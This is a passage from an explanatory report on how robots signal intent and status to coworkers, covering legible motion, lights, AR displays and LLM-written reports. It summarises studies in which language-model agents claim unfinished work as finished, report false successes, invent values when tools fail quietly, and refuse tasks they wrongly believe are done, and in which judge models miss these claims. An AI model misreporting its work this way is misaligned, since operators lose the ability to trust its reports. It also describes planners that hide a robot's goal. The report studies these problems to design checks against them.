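| (1.2, 1.6), on the direct line | 0 m | 1.84 m | 0.86 | 5.0 m |
| (2, 0), swung out to the right | 1.12 m | 3.40 m | 0.91 | 6.1 m |

On the direct line, Dock 4 gets a weight of e<sup>0</sup>, or 1, and Dock 3 gets e<sup>−1.84</sup>, or 0.16. The probability of Dock 4 is therefore 1/1.16, or 0.86.

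To rate a whole trip, Dragan and Srinivasa average the probability of the true goal *G*\* over the trip's duration *T*, giving early moments more weight:

$$\text{legibility} = \frac{\int_0^T P(G^* \mid \text{path up to } t)\,(T - t)\,dt}{\int_0^T (T - t)\,dt}$$

At a constant speed, the three trips score about 0.62, 0.77 and 0.83. The wide swing is the most legible, but it isn't obviously the best choice. With it, Dana reaches 90 percent certainty after 1.9 metres instead of 2.3, a quarter of a second sooner at 1.5 metres per second, but the trip takes three-quarters of a second longer. If the robot drives straight ahead and turns late, she doesn't reach that certainty until 3.4 metres, so avoiding a late turn helps her much more than exaggerating the turn does.

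The probabilities also depend on how much a detour surprises people. If each extra metre counted half as much, the direct line would give 0.71 and the wide swing 0.76.

In a narrow aisle, the robot can't swing out or cut the corner. It has to drive straight to the junction whichever way it will turn, so its movement can't show the turn in advance. It needs another kind of signal to tell people where it is going.

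### Lights compared with speech and gestures

*Legible and Intuitive Multi-modal Robot State and Intent Communication* (Schreiter, Rüppel and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct comparison of such signals. In one version, a mobile robot base signalled only with a strip of LED lights. In the other, the base also carried a NAO, a small humanoid robot that spoke, pointed and turned its head. Online, 97 people watched short videos of the robot, and 139 visitors to the Deutsches Museum in Munich watched it in person in groups of 5 to 30. After each message, participants chose its meaning from six answers, so random guessing would have been right 17 percent of the time.

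| Message | Lights | NAO | Correct with lights | Correct with NAO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wants attention | White, pulsing twice a second | Waves and asks for assistance | 39% | 85% |
| Has an error | Red, pulsing once a second | Shakes its head, crosses its arms and reports an error | 77% | 91% |
| About to turn left | Yellow, sweeping along the strip | Looks and points left and says "Turning left" | 33% | 77% |

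These figures combine the two groups. When the robot signalled an error, nearly one person in four misread the red light and only one in eleven misread the NAO, a difference too large to put down to chance. This contradicts Schreiter and colleagues' conclusion that lights are "equally effective" for simple states such as errors. Their advice to use lights for status and richer signals for intended movement still makes sense, because the gap between the light and the NAO was three times as wide for turns as for errors.

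Across all five messages in the study, the average share of correct answers fell from 65 percent online to 35 percent in the museum, with the largest drop for the lights. The museum was a fairly easy setting because screens and room dividers kept distractions out and the robot stopped before it signalled a turn. In a warehouse, people would be working and the robot might not stop. But the participants had no training. Coworkers see the same lights every day and could learn a code that puzzles a museum visitor, though the study can't show how much they would learn.

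It also can't show which part of the NAO's performance mattered most, since speech, pointing and gaze mostly came together. This matters at sites that can't put a humanoid on every cart, because a loudspeaker might be enough. The only test without speech used a message about a blocked path. When the NAO spoke, 54 percent of people took this message for an error, compared with 28 percent when it only gestured and 77 percent with the red light. These figures may understate how well people understood the speech, because none of the six answers mentioned a blocked path. Someone who understood the spoken request to clear the obstacle might well have chosen "tried to get attention".

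Earlier research on industrial robots supports the same conclusion. Schreiter and colleagues cite a 2023 study of factory robot lights by Bacula and others as evidence that lights can convey basic status and movement. They cite a 2024 warehouse study by Bhattathiri and others as evidence that people can easily misread abstract signals when the message is as specific as a destination.

### What a colour means

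In the museum, the robot's lights pulsed red for both an internal error and a blocked path. People should leave the robot to a technician in the first case and move the forklift out of its way in the second, so knowing only that something is wrong doesn't help Dana decide what to do.

Green is no clearer. The robot pulsed green both between jobs and while planning its next one, so a green robot might stand still for an hour or drive off in a second. People may also read green as permission to walk in front of a robot or load it, as Dana did at the top of the ramp.

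Schreiter and colleagues note that current industrial standards give little guidance on how to turn information into legible signals, so two manufacturers can choose different codes. In their study, yellow meant the robot was about to turn, but on another make it might mean a low battery or a failed brake test. In a mixed fleet, a coworker would have to recognise a robot's make before she could interpret its light. A site can avoid this by specifying one set of colours in its purchase contracts. It can also give each meaning its own flash pattern or symbol, since some people can't tell red from green.

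### Tests of legible movement

A robot can signal its goal by how it moves, without a lamp or loudspeaker, and several experiments have tested whether people interpret movement as the formula predicts. Dragan and Srinivasa recruited 432 people online to watch slowed-down videos of a dot, a robot arm or a human arm moving towards one of two objects. In one part of the experiment, viewers stopped the video as soon as they thought they knew the goal, and scored higher for being right earlier. They averaged 6.75 on the legible paths and 5.73 on the predictable ones, compared with 2.5 for random guessing. The type of path explained only about 2 percent of the variation in scores.

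Other participants rated how well each path matched their expectations. The predictable path scored higher for the dot and the human arm but not for the robot arm. When Dragan and Srinivasa asked five more people how they expected the robot arm to move, each gave a different answer. One thought the hand was too big to reach straight in without knocking over the other object. The formula needs a cost function that reflects what people expect, but people may disagree about what is efficient for an unfamiliar machine.

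A second experiment, with 297 usable responses, varied how far the dot exaggerated its path. Legibility rose with exaggeration at first, then levelled off. In a follow-up, 90 people watched only the first half of a path. The most exaggerated version made them less confident than a moderate one did, and more likely to think the dot was going to neither object. A robot that swings too wide looks lost or broken, so Dragan and Srinivasa limit how far its path may depart from the expected one.

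In *Legibot*, Amirian, Abrini and Chetouani (2024) built a planner for mobile robots that keeps recalculating the robot's path as people move. The planner works out the path the robot would take to each possible goal, then favours directions that resemble the path to the true goal and differ from the rest. The researchers showed 132 people videos of a simulated restaurant from a seated customer's viewpoint and asked whom the robot was approaching.

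On a score from 0 to 1 that gave early answers more weight, the legible planner had a confidence interval of 0.75 to 0.85, compared with 0.5 to 0.6 for an ordinary planner. The whole advantage came in the first half of the trip. By the third quarter the two planners no longer differed significantly, because people could tell the goal from the ordinary path too. Amirian and colleagues warn that their method can make a robot zigzag to avoid resembling the wrong paths.

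All these participants sat at a screen with nothing else to do. Scores for lights and speech were much lower in the museum tests than in the online ones, so legible driving may well do worse on a real floor than in these videos.

### Floor arrows, sounds, screens and headsets

A projector on the robot can draw an arrow on the floor where the robot is about to drive. This removes doubt about whose left is meant, and people can see the arrow without looking at the robot. Amirian and colleagues mention studies of projected arrows and flashing lights by Hetherington and others, and of sounds by Angelopoulos and others, but caution that such signals may not suit every robot and site. If the robot is moving at 1.5 metres per second, an arrow that reaches 3 metres ahead gives people 2 seconds' notice, unless a pallet or bright sunlight hides it.

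Sound reaches people who are facing the other way, which no light or movement can do. A screen can explain what a standing robot will do next, but it is of little use once the robot is moving. Dana can read a screen from about a metre away, and a moving robot covers that distance in two-thirds of a second.

Augmented reality glasses, which overlay graphics on the wearer's view, can display a robot's whole route, even where a shelf hides it. *Better Situational Awareness in AR-HRC?* (Qu, Fronk and colleagues, 2026) compared such glasses with a phone app. Thirty people worked through an obstacle course with a four-legged robot in a simulated search-and-rescue task. Both displays showed the robot's position and its planned path for the next 4.5 metres. During the task, the researchers questioned participants about the robot and their surroundings.

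People with the glasses were better at noticing the robot, but no better at understanding what it was doing or anticipating what it would do next. They were also no more aware of their surroundings. Eye tracking suggested this was because the attention they no longer gave the map went to the graphics. Both groups had the same information about the robot's path, so the result shows only that moving it from a phone to glasses didn't help people anticipate, not that displaying a path is useless.

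Graphics can also hide what a worker needs to see. In *ARTOO-DARTU* (Fronk, Ye and colleagues, 2026), 34 people wore a headset and worked with a small robot in a game modelled on warehouse picking. The headset showed the robot's position, condition and planned path. When these graphics were set to become transparent whenever they covered a label or an object, participants were 61 percent faster at the parts of the task that required seeing the real world.

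Displaying the robot's information improved performance by up to 46 percent, but only with that setting on. The abstract gives this gain for the whole task and the introduction gives it for the parts that depended on seeing real objects, so it is unclear how much faster the whole task became. Hospital visitors won't be wearing headsets, so this hardly matters for them.

### Many robots and many onlookers

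Most of these experiments had one robot and a few possible goals. Suppose a packing table stands at (0, 4), midway between the two docks in the earlier example, and the robot could be going there instead. Adding this third goal lowers the probability of Dock 4 from 0.86 to 0.60 after 2 metres on the direct line, and from 0.91 to 0.73 after the wide swing. A robot bound for the table can't exaggerate its path, because steering to either side would suggest a dock. When it is halfway there, an observer would assign a probability of only 0.48 to the table.

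*Through the Clutter* (Schmidt-Wolf, Becker and colleagues, 2024) found that clutter had a similar effect when people watched a robot arm. Forty people guessed which object a real arm was reaching for, first among 5 objects in a row and then among 20 crowded together. Their guesses were much further off with 20. Two methods of planning the arm's movement did equally well with 5 objects, but one was clearly better with 20. A vendor's demonstration on an empty floor may therefore be a poor guide to which system's movements people will find easier to predict between full shelves.

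People also watch the robot from different places. Schreiter and colleagues describe the yellow light for a left turn as sweeping from left to right. That is correct for someone facing the robot, but it would suggest a right turn to someone walking behind it. Legibot's planner is meant to keep the robot within the field of view of the person it is serving, which Amirian and colleagues set at 120 degrees. This suits a restaurant robot approaching one customer, but a transport robot may have five people around it, and swinging out to show one of them where it is going can bring it closer to another. In one of Dragan and Srinivasa's examples, the legible path passes much nearer to an obstacle than people would expect.

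With sound, the robots drown each other out. If 12 robots within earshot each make a two-second announcement once a minute, at unrelated times, about half of the announcements will overlap with another. "Turning left" also doesn't help Dana much when she can't tell which robot it came from. The fleet control could reduce the noise by letting robots speak only when somebody is near their path.

Headset graphics also become more cluttered as robots are added. Fronk and colleagues simulated a warehouse worker with graphics floating above every robot. With 2 robots, the graphics hid the shelf label the worker needed about 0.1 percent of the time. With 10 robots, they hid it 0.8 percent of the time, or 0.4 percent counting only labels within the worker's view. Fronk and colleagues consider this a significant problem, though 0.4 percent of an eight-hour shift is only about two minutes. Hiding an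 approaching robot would matter more, but the simulation did not measure that.

Robots have less need to signal to each other because the fleet control already has their planned paths. It can send two of them through a junction with half a metre to spare. Dana hasn't seen either route, so the robots seem to her about to collide, and she may jump out of the way of one and into the path of the other. If she needs to know the route to stay safe, sharing it only between the robots and the fleet control falls short of honest reporting, regardless of the legal duties described in a later section. As a simple remedy, the fleet control could switch on a robot's arrow or voice whenever its route passes close to a person.

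### Signals that are surer than the plan

A legibility score measures how well people understand a robot's signals, whether or not the signals are true. In the museum, an experimenter triggered the signals by remote control, and the robot had no fault when it announced an error. That is fine for measuring comprehension, but a high score is no evidence of honesty, and a false signal that everyone understands can do more harm than one that nobody notices.

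Most false signals of intent were probably true when the robot first gave them. Suppose a robot signals a left turn and a worker steps to the right to let it pass. A second later, the fleet control system closes the left aisle and sends the robot right. The worker is now in the robot's way because she believed the signal.

Signaling a move earlier gives people more time to react but makes it more likely that the plan will change after the signal is shown. If the fleet control system changes a robot's next turn once every five minutes on average, a signal shown 3 seconds ahead will be wrong about 1 percent of the time, and one shown 30 seconds ahead nearly 10 percent. A sensible rule would be to signal only the next few seconds of movement and treat the signal as a commitment. If the plan has to change, the robot stops, cancels the old signal, and shows the new one for just as long before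 it moves. This delays the robot by a few seconds, but only on the rare occasions when the plan changes at the last moment.

A signal can also overstate how settled a plan is. Suppose the fleet control estimates a 55 percent chance of sending this robot to Dock 4, depending on whether another robot clears it. If the robot swings out to (2, 0) before that is decided, an observer who reasons like the model will give Dock 4 a probability of 0.91. The movement overstates the plan's certainty, even though Dock 4 is the most likely destination. Driving straight ahead would be honest and would leave Dana's estimate at 0.50. Waiting at the start would be just as honest and would leave more room for a clear turn later.

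*Legible Shared Autonomy* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) ties the strength of the signal to the robot's confidence. A person steers a robot arm with a joystick, and the arm helps by guessing which object the person wants and moving in a way that reveals the guess. The arm takes a larger share of control only once its confidence in the guess passes a threshold of 0.6. At a confidence of 0.8, the confidence factor in the formula is half its maximum.

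In tests with 20 people in simulation and 15 with a physical arm, users understood the robot's guesses better and needed less effort than with ordinary assistance. But when the user lets go of the joystick, the arm takes over completely, however uncertain its guess is. It moves as clearly as before towards the object it rates most likely, so the guess would look more certain to an observer than it is.

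Friendly wording can also make a report unclear. In Fronk and colleagues' headset system, a thought bubble above the robot reads "I'm a little tired!" when its battery drops from 100 to 75 percent. People are unlikely to believe that the robot feels tired, but anyone who sends the robot to charge because of the message will interrupt its work while it still has three-quarters of its charge.

### Movement that shows what a robot cannot do

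A robot can fail at a task before anyone can see what it was trying to do. An arm that can't lift a heavy cup stands still with its hand on the cup and looks just like an arm that has lost power. *Expressing Robot Incapability* (Kwon, Huang and Dragan, 2018) describes software that shows what the arm was attempting. The software keeps the hand where it is stuck and calculates a motion in which the elbow, shoulder and base move as the hand would have moved if the task had worked. With the heavy cup, the elbow rises while the hand stays down. The calculation takes between half a second and a few seconds, so a robot could do it on the spot.

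They chose the motion's speed and number of repetitions through two preliminary studies of 60 people each. Viewers preferred a fast attempt followed by a slower return, and three repetitions rather than one. In the main study, 120 people watched videos of a simulated robot failing at one of five tasks, such as lifting the cup, opening a locked cabinet or pushing a shelf that wouldn't move. Half saw the new motion, and the other half saw the robot repeat the failed action, which was the established method.

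With the new motion, 95 percent of viewers picked the correct goal, compared with 60 percent for simple repetition. They were less successful at identifying why the robot failed. The average rank of the true cause, out of five possible causes, improved from 3.0 to 2.0, so many viewers still ranked another cause first. Some of the confusion was probably because one of the five causes was that the robot wasn't strong enough, which is hard to tell apart from the object being too heavy.

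By the time the robot makes this motion, its software has already established that the task is impossible. The attempt is therefore a performance, somewhat like that of the robot that acted out pain in the study of deception. But it passes the test of an honest report because it truthfully shows what the robot was meant to do and what stopped it.

The method works only when a robot can't move its hand any further. Kwon and colleagues acknowledge that the method can't express a failed grip or a fault in perception. It is of little use to a transport robot with a dirty scanner, and a robot with a worn brake shouldn't demonstrate the fault on a ramp. A robot stuck behind a pallet could roll back and forth, a strategy Kobayashi and Yamada described in 2005, but a person beside it might think it was about to drive off. A loudspeaker message such as "Path blocked, please move the pallet" would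 be safer and easier to understand.

### Movement that hides the goal

The formula for making a robot's goal clear also works for concealing it. If the robot bound for Dock 4 first swings out to (−2, 0), the observer's probability for Dock 4 drops to 0.09, leaving 0.91 for Dock 3. The detour lengthens the trip to 8.4 metres.

*From Legible to Inscrutable Trajectories* (Yammanuru, Lusardi and colleagues, 2026) presents a planner that looks for a path that is legible to some observers and illegible to others. Each observer has a region they can see and a number from −1 to 1, which is positive if the path should be legible to them and negative if they should not learn the goal. Illegibility is one minus legibility, measured over the part of the path the observer can see. To mislead someone, the robot can head for a decoy, keep several goals equally likely, or stay out of that person's sight.

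Yammanuru and colleagues have adversaries in mind, such as opponents in games or military operations, but an ordinary site could use this too. A hospital might not want strangers to know which robot is taking opioids to which ward. However, a stranger in a corridor also has to avoid being run over, and she can't see which number the planner has given her.

The three methods affect her safety quite differently. A decoy makes her confident of the wrong direction, so she may step into the robot's path when it turns. An ambiguous path is safer because she knows she can't tell where the robot is going, and she can wait. Keeping out of sight is the safest, as long as the robot doesn't come round a corner unannounced. A hospital could also hide the drugs by sending them in the same closed cabinets as the clean linen, and let every robot signal its turns truthfully.

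## Reports composed by language models and learned controllers

On the robots described so far, an engineer has written the rule that turns readings into a report, such as "show 'Ready' if the mode is automatic and the error list is empty". Some newer robots have no such rule. In some of them, a large language model, the type of program behind chatbots, plans the robot's work and generates a description of the result. In others, a neural network turns camera images directly into arm movements and produces no report.

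### From tool call to summary

Shaji, Huppertz and colleagues (2026), in *From Language to Action*, built a robot of the first kind in a simulated two-room household. The language model acts by calling tools, small programs that each do one thing and return text, and has no direct connection to the motors. "Look-Around" lists the objects nearby, "Move-To" drives to a place on the map, and "Grab" and "Place" handle objects. To finish, the model calls "End-Task" with a report containing the task, a verdict of success or failure, and a summary of what it did.

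No other part of the system keeps track of what has moved where. The model has to infer this from the text the tools have returned, so its verdict is not a measurement.

Suppose Dana asks a robot like this to take twelve crates to Dock 4. A false statement can enter its report at five points.

| Step | Example of an error |
|---|---|
| The tool checks its action | It finds the hand close to the crate and counts that as a grip |
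| The tool returns text | It sends "ok" with an empty or outdated value |
| The model infers what happened | It overlooks a failed step, or assumes that an action worked |
| The model writes the summary | "All crates delivered", with no mention of the one it dropped |
| The system stores the report | The next plan starts from a delivery that never took place |

The first error can't occur in the simulation because any object within reach of the hand attaches to it. On a real robot, a tool that checked only whether the object was close to the hand would have the same flaw as the brake check that never measured the grip.

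### Believed and actual success

Shaji and colleagues gave the robot two tasks. It first had to put a mug, a box and a cube into a cupboard. Then it had to swap the mug and the cube, which meant finding a temporary place for one of them. After each run, they compared the model's assessment of whether it had succeeded, which they call its believed success, with the simulator's record of where the objects were.

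| Model | Cupboard: runs | Cupboard: success | Swap: runs | Swap: success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 84 | 100% | 81 | 44.4% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 18 | 100% | 16 | 100% |
| Qwen3 Coder | 400 | 80% | 320 | 66.2% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 311 | 100% | 306 | 75.5% |

DeepSeek V3.1 reported success on all 306 of its swaps but failed about 75 of them. An operator who read "success" would therefore have faced the same 24.5 percent chance of failure as one who read nothing. GPT-4.1 and Qwen3 Coder also overestimated their success considerably. Claude 4 Sonnet never failed, so its runs don't show how it would have reported a failure, and 16 successes out of 16 are compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 17 percent.

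Some failures happened before the robot moved. The model would treat the swap as already done and refuse to start, and Shaji and colleagues counted a failure after ten such refusals. The equivalent in a warehouse would be a robot reporting that it had delivered a crate that was still on the shelf.

False verdicts could also affect later tasks. The system saved each report, labelled with the model's own verdict, to a memory that the model could search before starting a new task. As memories accumulated, GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek improved slightly, while Qwen3 Coder got slightly worse at the swap. Shaji and colleagues suspect that failed runs stored as successes caused the decline, but they did not test this separately. The memories did reduce the number of tool calls, so a robot with a false memory may repeat the same mistake with fewer calls.

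The models date from 2025, and DeepSeek was heavily compressed, which may have made it less capable than the original. The objects always started in the same places, and the robot received their positions as text instead of recognising them by camera. A real robot would be able to make more kinds of mistakes about its work.

### Unfinished work reported as finished

Evidence on newer models comes from software agents, which are language models that call tools to work on computer files. They write their reports the same way the household robot does, and researchers can check the claims against a complete log.

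In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) asked twelve models to review sets of files, for example to audit the security of a billing service or vet a collection of mathematical proofs. The researchers also asked each model to report how it scoped its review. Their test, OverclaimBench, has no broken tools or pressure to lie, and every set of files is small enough for each model to process. A file counts as covered if the model has received even one line that appears only in that file.

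| Outcome | Runs | Share of 1,140 |
|---|---|---|
| Covered every file | 366 | 32.1% |
| Missed files and admitted it | 152 | 13.3% |
| Missed files and left this out | 213 | 18.7% |
| Missed files and claimed a full review | 409 | 35.9% |

67.9 percent of the reviews were incomplete, and 80.4 percent of those had a misleading report. The third row is omission and the fourth is overclaiming, and the balance between them varied greatly between models. Claude Opus 5 falsely claimed a full review in 36 of its 61 incomplete runs and admitted the gap in the other 25. Grok-4.6 made that false claim in only 8 of 82 but did not mention the gap in another 54. Grok would appear far more honest than Claude if only false statements were counted.

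The false claims hid defects that Smyth and colleagues had planted in the files. Runs whose reports falsely claimed a full review missed 58 percent of these defects, compared with 32 percent for runs that covered every file. Runs whose reports admitted a gap missed 77 percent, but their readers had a reason to check the files again.

These rates come from only five tasks, which the researchers made demanding because simpler ones did not reliably produce the behaviour. The rates can't be used to predict how often a delivery robot will misreport a delivery. The closest match in a fleet is work that leaves no visible trace, such as checking forty fire extinguishers at night. If the robot visits thirty and reports that it has checked them all, nobody will notice in the morning. But the fleet control can catch this particular false report because it receives every waypoint the robot passes.

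Smyth and colleagues suggest that training may reward reports that make work look finished, because a grader often can't tell finished work from a convincing account of it. They did not test this explanation. OpenAI had earlier trained a model on impossible tasks and rewarded it for admitting failure, but its later GPT-5.6 models still gave misleading reports in 93.6 percent of their incomplete runs.

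### False success and the trouble with judges

An agent that fails a task can admit the failure or report a false success, claiming that the task is complete when the state of the world shows that it is not. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, classified 1,730 failed runs of customer-service agents from eight model families. False successes made up 45 to 48 percent of failures in airline and retail tasks, but only 3 percent in telecom tasks.

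The agents made fewer false claims in the telecom tasks, possibly because the simulated customer could check the result independently. Advani rightly calls this a hypothesis, since telecom was the only such domain and may have differed in other ways. If the explanation is right, a robot's report of a delivery to a staffed dock, where someone can check it, will be more reliable than its report of a night inspection.

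A second set of runs came from agents that worked with shopping, music and payment apps and wrote "success" or "fail" into a database field. Two of the four agent designs wrote "success" whenever they finished, whatever the outcome, so Advani excluded them. In the other two, the agents wrote "success" in 1,425 of the 1,879 failed runs with a verdict (75.8 percent). A language model filled in this status field, although having only two permitted values makes it look like a measurement.

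Companies often ask a second language model to read the log and judge whether the first one succeeded. Advani tested five such judges on the customer-service runs, with several sets of instructions, and measured how well they separated false successes from real ones. The best judge scored 0.64, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation. The judges tended to take confident closing sentences as evidence that the work was done, and giving them the full task specification did not help.

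A simple statistical program that counted word patterns scored about 0.83 on tasks it had not seen. If people could review a tenth of all runs, this program would lead them to 72 percent of the false successes, compared with 13 percent for the best judge. But half of the runs it flagged were fine, and its score fell below 0.7 when it was trained on airline tasks and tested on retail tasks, or the reverse. A fleet would have to train such a program on its own labelled runs. The judges were models from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may do better.

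### Tools that fail quietly

In *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026) examined the second step, in which a tool returns its text. They wrote 1,024 questions, such as requests for a stock count or a sensor reading, that a model could answer only by calling a tool, and they made every tool return an unusable response. Some responses had the status "error". Others had the status "ok", but the value was missing, garbled or out of date.

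An answer counted as dishonest if the model gave a value anyway, or declined for an invented reason such as company policy. The main results cover 688 questions that each tool should have been able to answer. The model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, was instructed to base its answer on the tool's value.

| Tool's response | Dishonest answers |
|---|---|
| "error": server fault or timeout | 0% |
| "ok", but cut off before the value | 3.5% |
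| "ok", but empty | 8.1% |
| "ok", but without the field requested | 14.0% |
| "ok", but out of date | 18.6% |
| "ok", but garbled | 23.3% |
| "ok", but with "[REDACTED]" as the value | 45.3% |

The overall rate was 14.1 percent. The model reported failures honestly when the tool declared them, and the dishonest answers came when the model had to notice the problem itself. The last row may overstate the problem, because answers that merely repeated "[REDACTED]" as the value also counted as dishonest, and any reader would see that something was wrong. The out-of-date readings are more worrying for a fleet because, as with the battery sensor with the loose cable, nothing in a sentence like "The battery is at 62 percent" would alert Dana. Models added a caution to a doubtful value in only one of 5,111 responses.

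Sethi and colleagues then added a short instruction to begin each answer with the line "retrieval_status: OK" or "retrieval_status: FAILED". Dishonest answers fell from 14.1 to 0.9 percent. Instructions to verify the value, without this explicit way to report failure, left the rate between 4.5 and 6.5 percent. The added instruction also reduced dishonest answers when used with the standard instructions of three widely available agent frameworks, though less completely. With CrewAI's standard instructions, the rate fell from 28.3 to 6.1 percent.

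Every tool in the experiment failed, so a model that always wrote "FAILED" would have had a perfect score. The results don't show how often the new line would make a model reject a good reading. Whoever runs a fleet would need to measure that before adopting the line, because operators who see "FAILED" beside working batteries will soon stop reading it.

### Controllers that write no report

A vision-language-action model (VLA) turns camera images and an instruction such as "put the mushroom on the plate" into arm movements. According to *SAFE* (2025), VLAs succeed in 80 to 90 percent of attempts at familiar tasks but only 30 to 60 percent of attempts at new ones. They have no error list, and in some of the recorded failures the hand missed the object and the arm still made the placing motion.

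Researchers therefore add a separate failure detector. Conventional fault detectors check for broken parts, but the controller can do the wrong thing while every part is working, so this detector has to check the controller's computation for signs of failure.

The SAFE detector reads the numbers inside the network just before they become movements. During failing runs, these numbers tend to fall into the same region even when the tasks differ. A small second network, trained on successful and failed runs, turns the numbers into a failure score. On simulated tasks new to the detector, the better of two versions scored 0.78 on the same scale as Advani's judges.

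*VLA-FAIL* (Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues, 2026) avoids the need for recorded failures by combining two other signals. One measures how far the controller's internal numbers are from those it produced on the training data, relative to their normal scatter. With only one number, this would be the same calculation as the NIS in the brake test. The other compares successive plans. A controller may plan 50 small movements, carry out the first 5 and plan again, so 45 steps of the old plan overlap with the new one. If the plans keep differing over these shared steps, for example with the hand going to the left of a cup in one and to the right in the next, the controller is probably failing.

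An alarm goes off if either signal crosses its threshold. In tests on real robot arms, the combination did well on most tasks, while each signal alone did well only on some. But on a block-handling task with one controller, the combination scored 0.81 on a combined measure of correct alarms and failures caught, while plan comparison alone scored 0.95. Plan comparison also can't work on a controller that plans only one movement at a time, such as OpenVLA. *FailureSpot* (2026) used OpenVLA and two other controllers to test a detector that scores each moment of a run.

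#### Where to put the threshold

Most of these detectors set their thresholds by conformal prediction. In a simple version, the designers record the highest failure score from each of 19 successful runs, sort the scores from lowest to highest, and set the threshold at the 18th. If the next successful run comes from the same conditions, its highest score is equally likely to rank anywhere from 1st to 20th among the 20 scores. It can exceed the threshold only if it ranks 19th or 20th, so the chance of a false alarm is at most 10 percent.

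This guarantee doesn't cover missed failures, and it no longer applies when conditions change. *SAFECAST* (2026) describes an attempt to make detectors more robust to such changes by choosing different data for training and for setting the threshold. Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing*, measured how much a change of task matters. They also compared several detectors by how often each raised the alarm before the failure became apparent.

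The score covers thresholds with false alarm rates from 0 to 40 percent. A perfect detector would score 100, and one that raised alarms at random would score about 20 or less.

| Detector | New tasks, simulated | New skills, simulated | New tasks, real arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| VLA-TuG (Podolinsky and colleagues) | 40.2 | 39.0 | 25.8 |
| SAFE, version with memory of earlier steps | 40.4 | 30.1 | 25.1 |
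| STAC, which compares plans | 28.0 | 21.5 | not tested |
| FailureSpot | 20.4 | 19.6 | not tested |

Podolinsky and colleagues trained VLA-TuG only on the part of each failed run before the failure. This seems to help most when the robot needs a skill that was missing from the training data. On the real arm, VLA-TuG's lead over SAFE is too small to be meaningful, and both perform close to chance. The researchers had to rebuild FailureSpot from its description, so the original might have performed better.

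With a conventional threshold set for a 20 percent false alarm rate, VLA-TuG had a 37 percent rate on new simulated tasks and caught 62 percent of failures in time. Podolinsky and colleagues also tried a stricter method that limits both missed failures and false alarms, and returns no threshold if the data can't support both limits. It returned a threshold in 7 of 14 test cases. In those seven, the false alarm rate on new tasks was 15.5 percent, and the detector caught 37 percent of failures in time. The comparison favours the stricter method because it excludes the cases where that method returned no threshold. But a site manager would benefit from learning, before the robot starts work, that its detector can't meet the requirements.

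These rates come from a set of simulated tasks in which 58 percent of runs failed (1,258 of 2,180). If a robot failed only 5 percent of its tasks, a false alarm rate of 15.5 percent and a timely detection rate of 37 percent would mean that at most 11 percent of its alarms were timely warnings of a real failure.

VLA-TuG also predicts the type of failure, such as a bad grip or the wrong object. On new simulated tasks, its first guess was right 20 to 26 percent of the time, compared with 14 percent by chance. Telling an operator "The grip is failing" would therefore overstate the evidence, while "This attempt may fail" would be honest. The study's ground truth also comes partly from a model, because Gemini labeled when each failure began in the videos.

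### Four rules for designers

The first rule is that a robot's status should come from measured fields, which the language model may explain but not set. "Delivered" should appear only if the robot has reached Dock 4 and its load sensor shows that the crate has gone. *PASS Is a Claim, Not an Observation* (2026) illustrates the risk of relying on the model's own report. A mechanical check of ten software fixes that agents had marked "PASS" failed four of them. In two of the four, the agent may have made the right fix but named the wrong file in its report. Ten claims are too few to estimate a general failure rate. Shaji and colleagues recommend a similar outside check before a robot's report enters its memory, but they have not tried it.

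Every tool should also declare its own failures. A battery tool that finds a four-day-old reading should return "error: no current reading" instead of "ok: 62". The difference between the "error" and "ok" rows in Sethi and colleagues' results strongly supports this, but they leave converting quiet failures into declared ones to future work. Someone would have to add checks for age, range and format to each tool, which is ordinary programming and would also help fleets that have no language model.

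A model needs a permitted way to report that an outcome is unknown. The household robot's "End-Task" tool allowed only success or failure. A third verdict would allow "Eleven crates delivered, one not verified", and someone could look for the twelfth. The fleet control's screen also needs a "not verified" category. Of the four rules, this one has the most direct test, the "FAILED" line, but that test involved text questions and models from 2025.

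The last rule is that a language model that coordinates several robots and summarises their work for the operator shouldn't pass on their claims unchecked. In a separate experiment with 1,200 runs, Smyth and colleagues required half of the agents to delegate parts of the review to other agents. With delegation, more reviews covered every file, but 83 to 100 percent of the reports on incomplete reviews were misleading, depending on the model. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) describes a lead agent that accepted quotations from another agent and filed them as "Four distinct outlets, zero contradictions" without opening any of the sources. In that study, agents checked each other's claims only where the software forced them to.

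An instruction to "please verify" may therefore not be enough for a fleet. The software could reject any line in the summary without a matching sensor record, though none of these studies has tested such a rule on robots. Without such a check, small error rates add up across a fleet. If each of 12 robots has an independent 5 percent chance of wrongly reporting that it has finished, a coordinator that combines their reports into "All work complete" will be wrong 46 percent of the time.

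## How reports change coworkers' trust and reliance

A fleet's reports help people only if they lead people to rely on the robots more when the robots can do the work and less when the robots can't. For example, an operator who reads "All work complete" at the end of a shift can go home or walk to the dock and count the crates. It makes sense to go home if such reports are nearly always true, but to count if they are often wrong.

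### How researchers measure calibration

Questionnaires are the easiest way to measure trust. One by Muir asks, among other things, to what extent people can count on a system to do its job. The answers depend partly on when people give them. *Interaction Needs and Opportunities for Failing Robots* (Morales, Carter and colleagues, 2019) cites two experiments by Desai and others on this point. Mistakes near the end of a session reduced trust the most when people rated the robot afterward, but early mistakes reduced it more when researchers tracked trust during the session.

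Researchers measure reliance by watching whether people look away from a robot, take over its controls or stand in its path. This behavior can differ from the trust people report in questionnaires. In a study by Salem and others, people rated a robot that had made mistakes as less trustworthy but still followed its instructions.

Neither measure shows whether the robot deserved the trust, because that also depends on what the robot could do. Suppose an operator supervises a robot on 100 jobs, and the robot would complete 80 on its own and fail the other 20. For each job, the operator can take over or leave the robot alone.

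| What the operator does | Needless takeovers | Failures left alone | Wrong decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves every job to the robot | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| Takes over 20 jobs at random | 16 | 16 | 32 |
| Takes over 20 jobs, including 15 that would fail | 5 | 5 | 10 |

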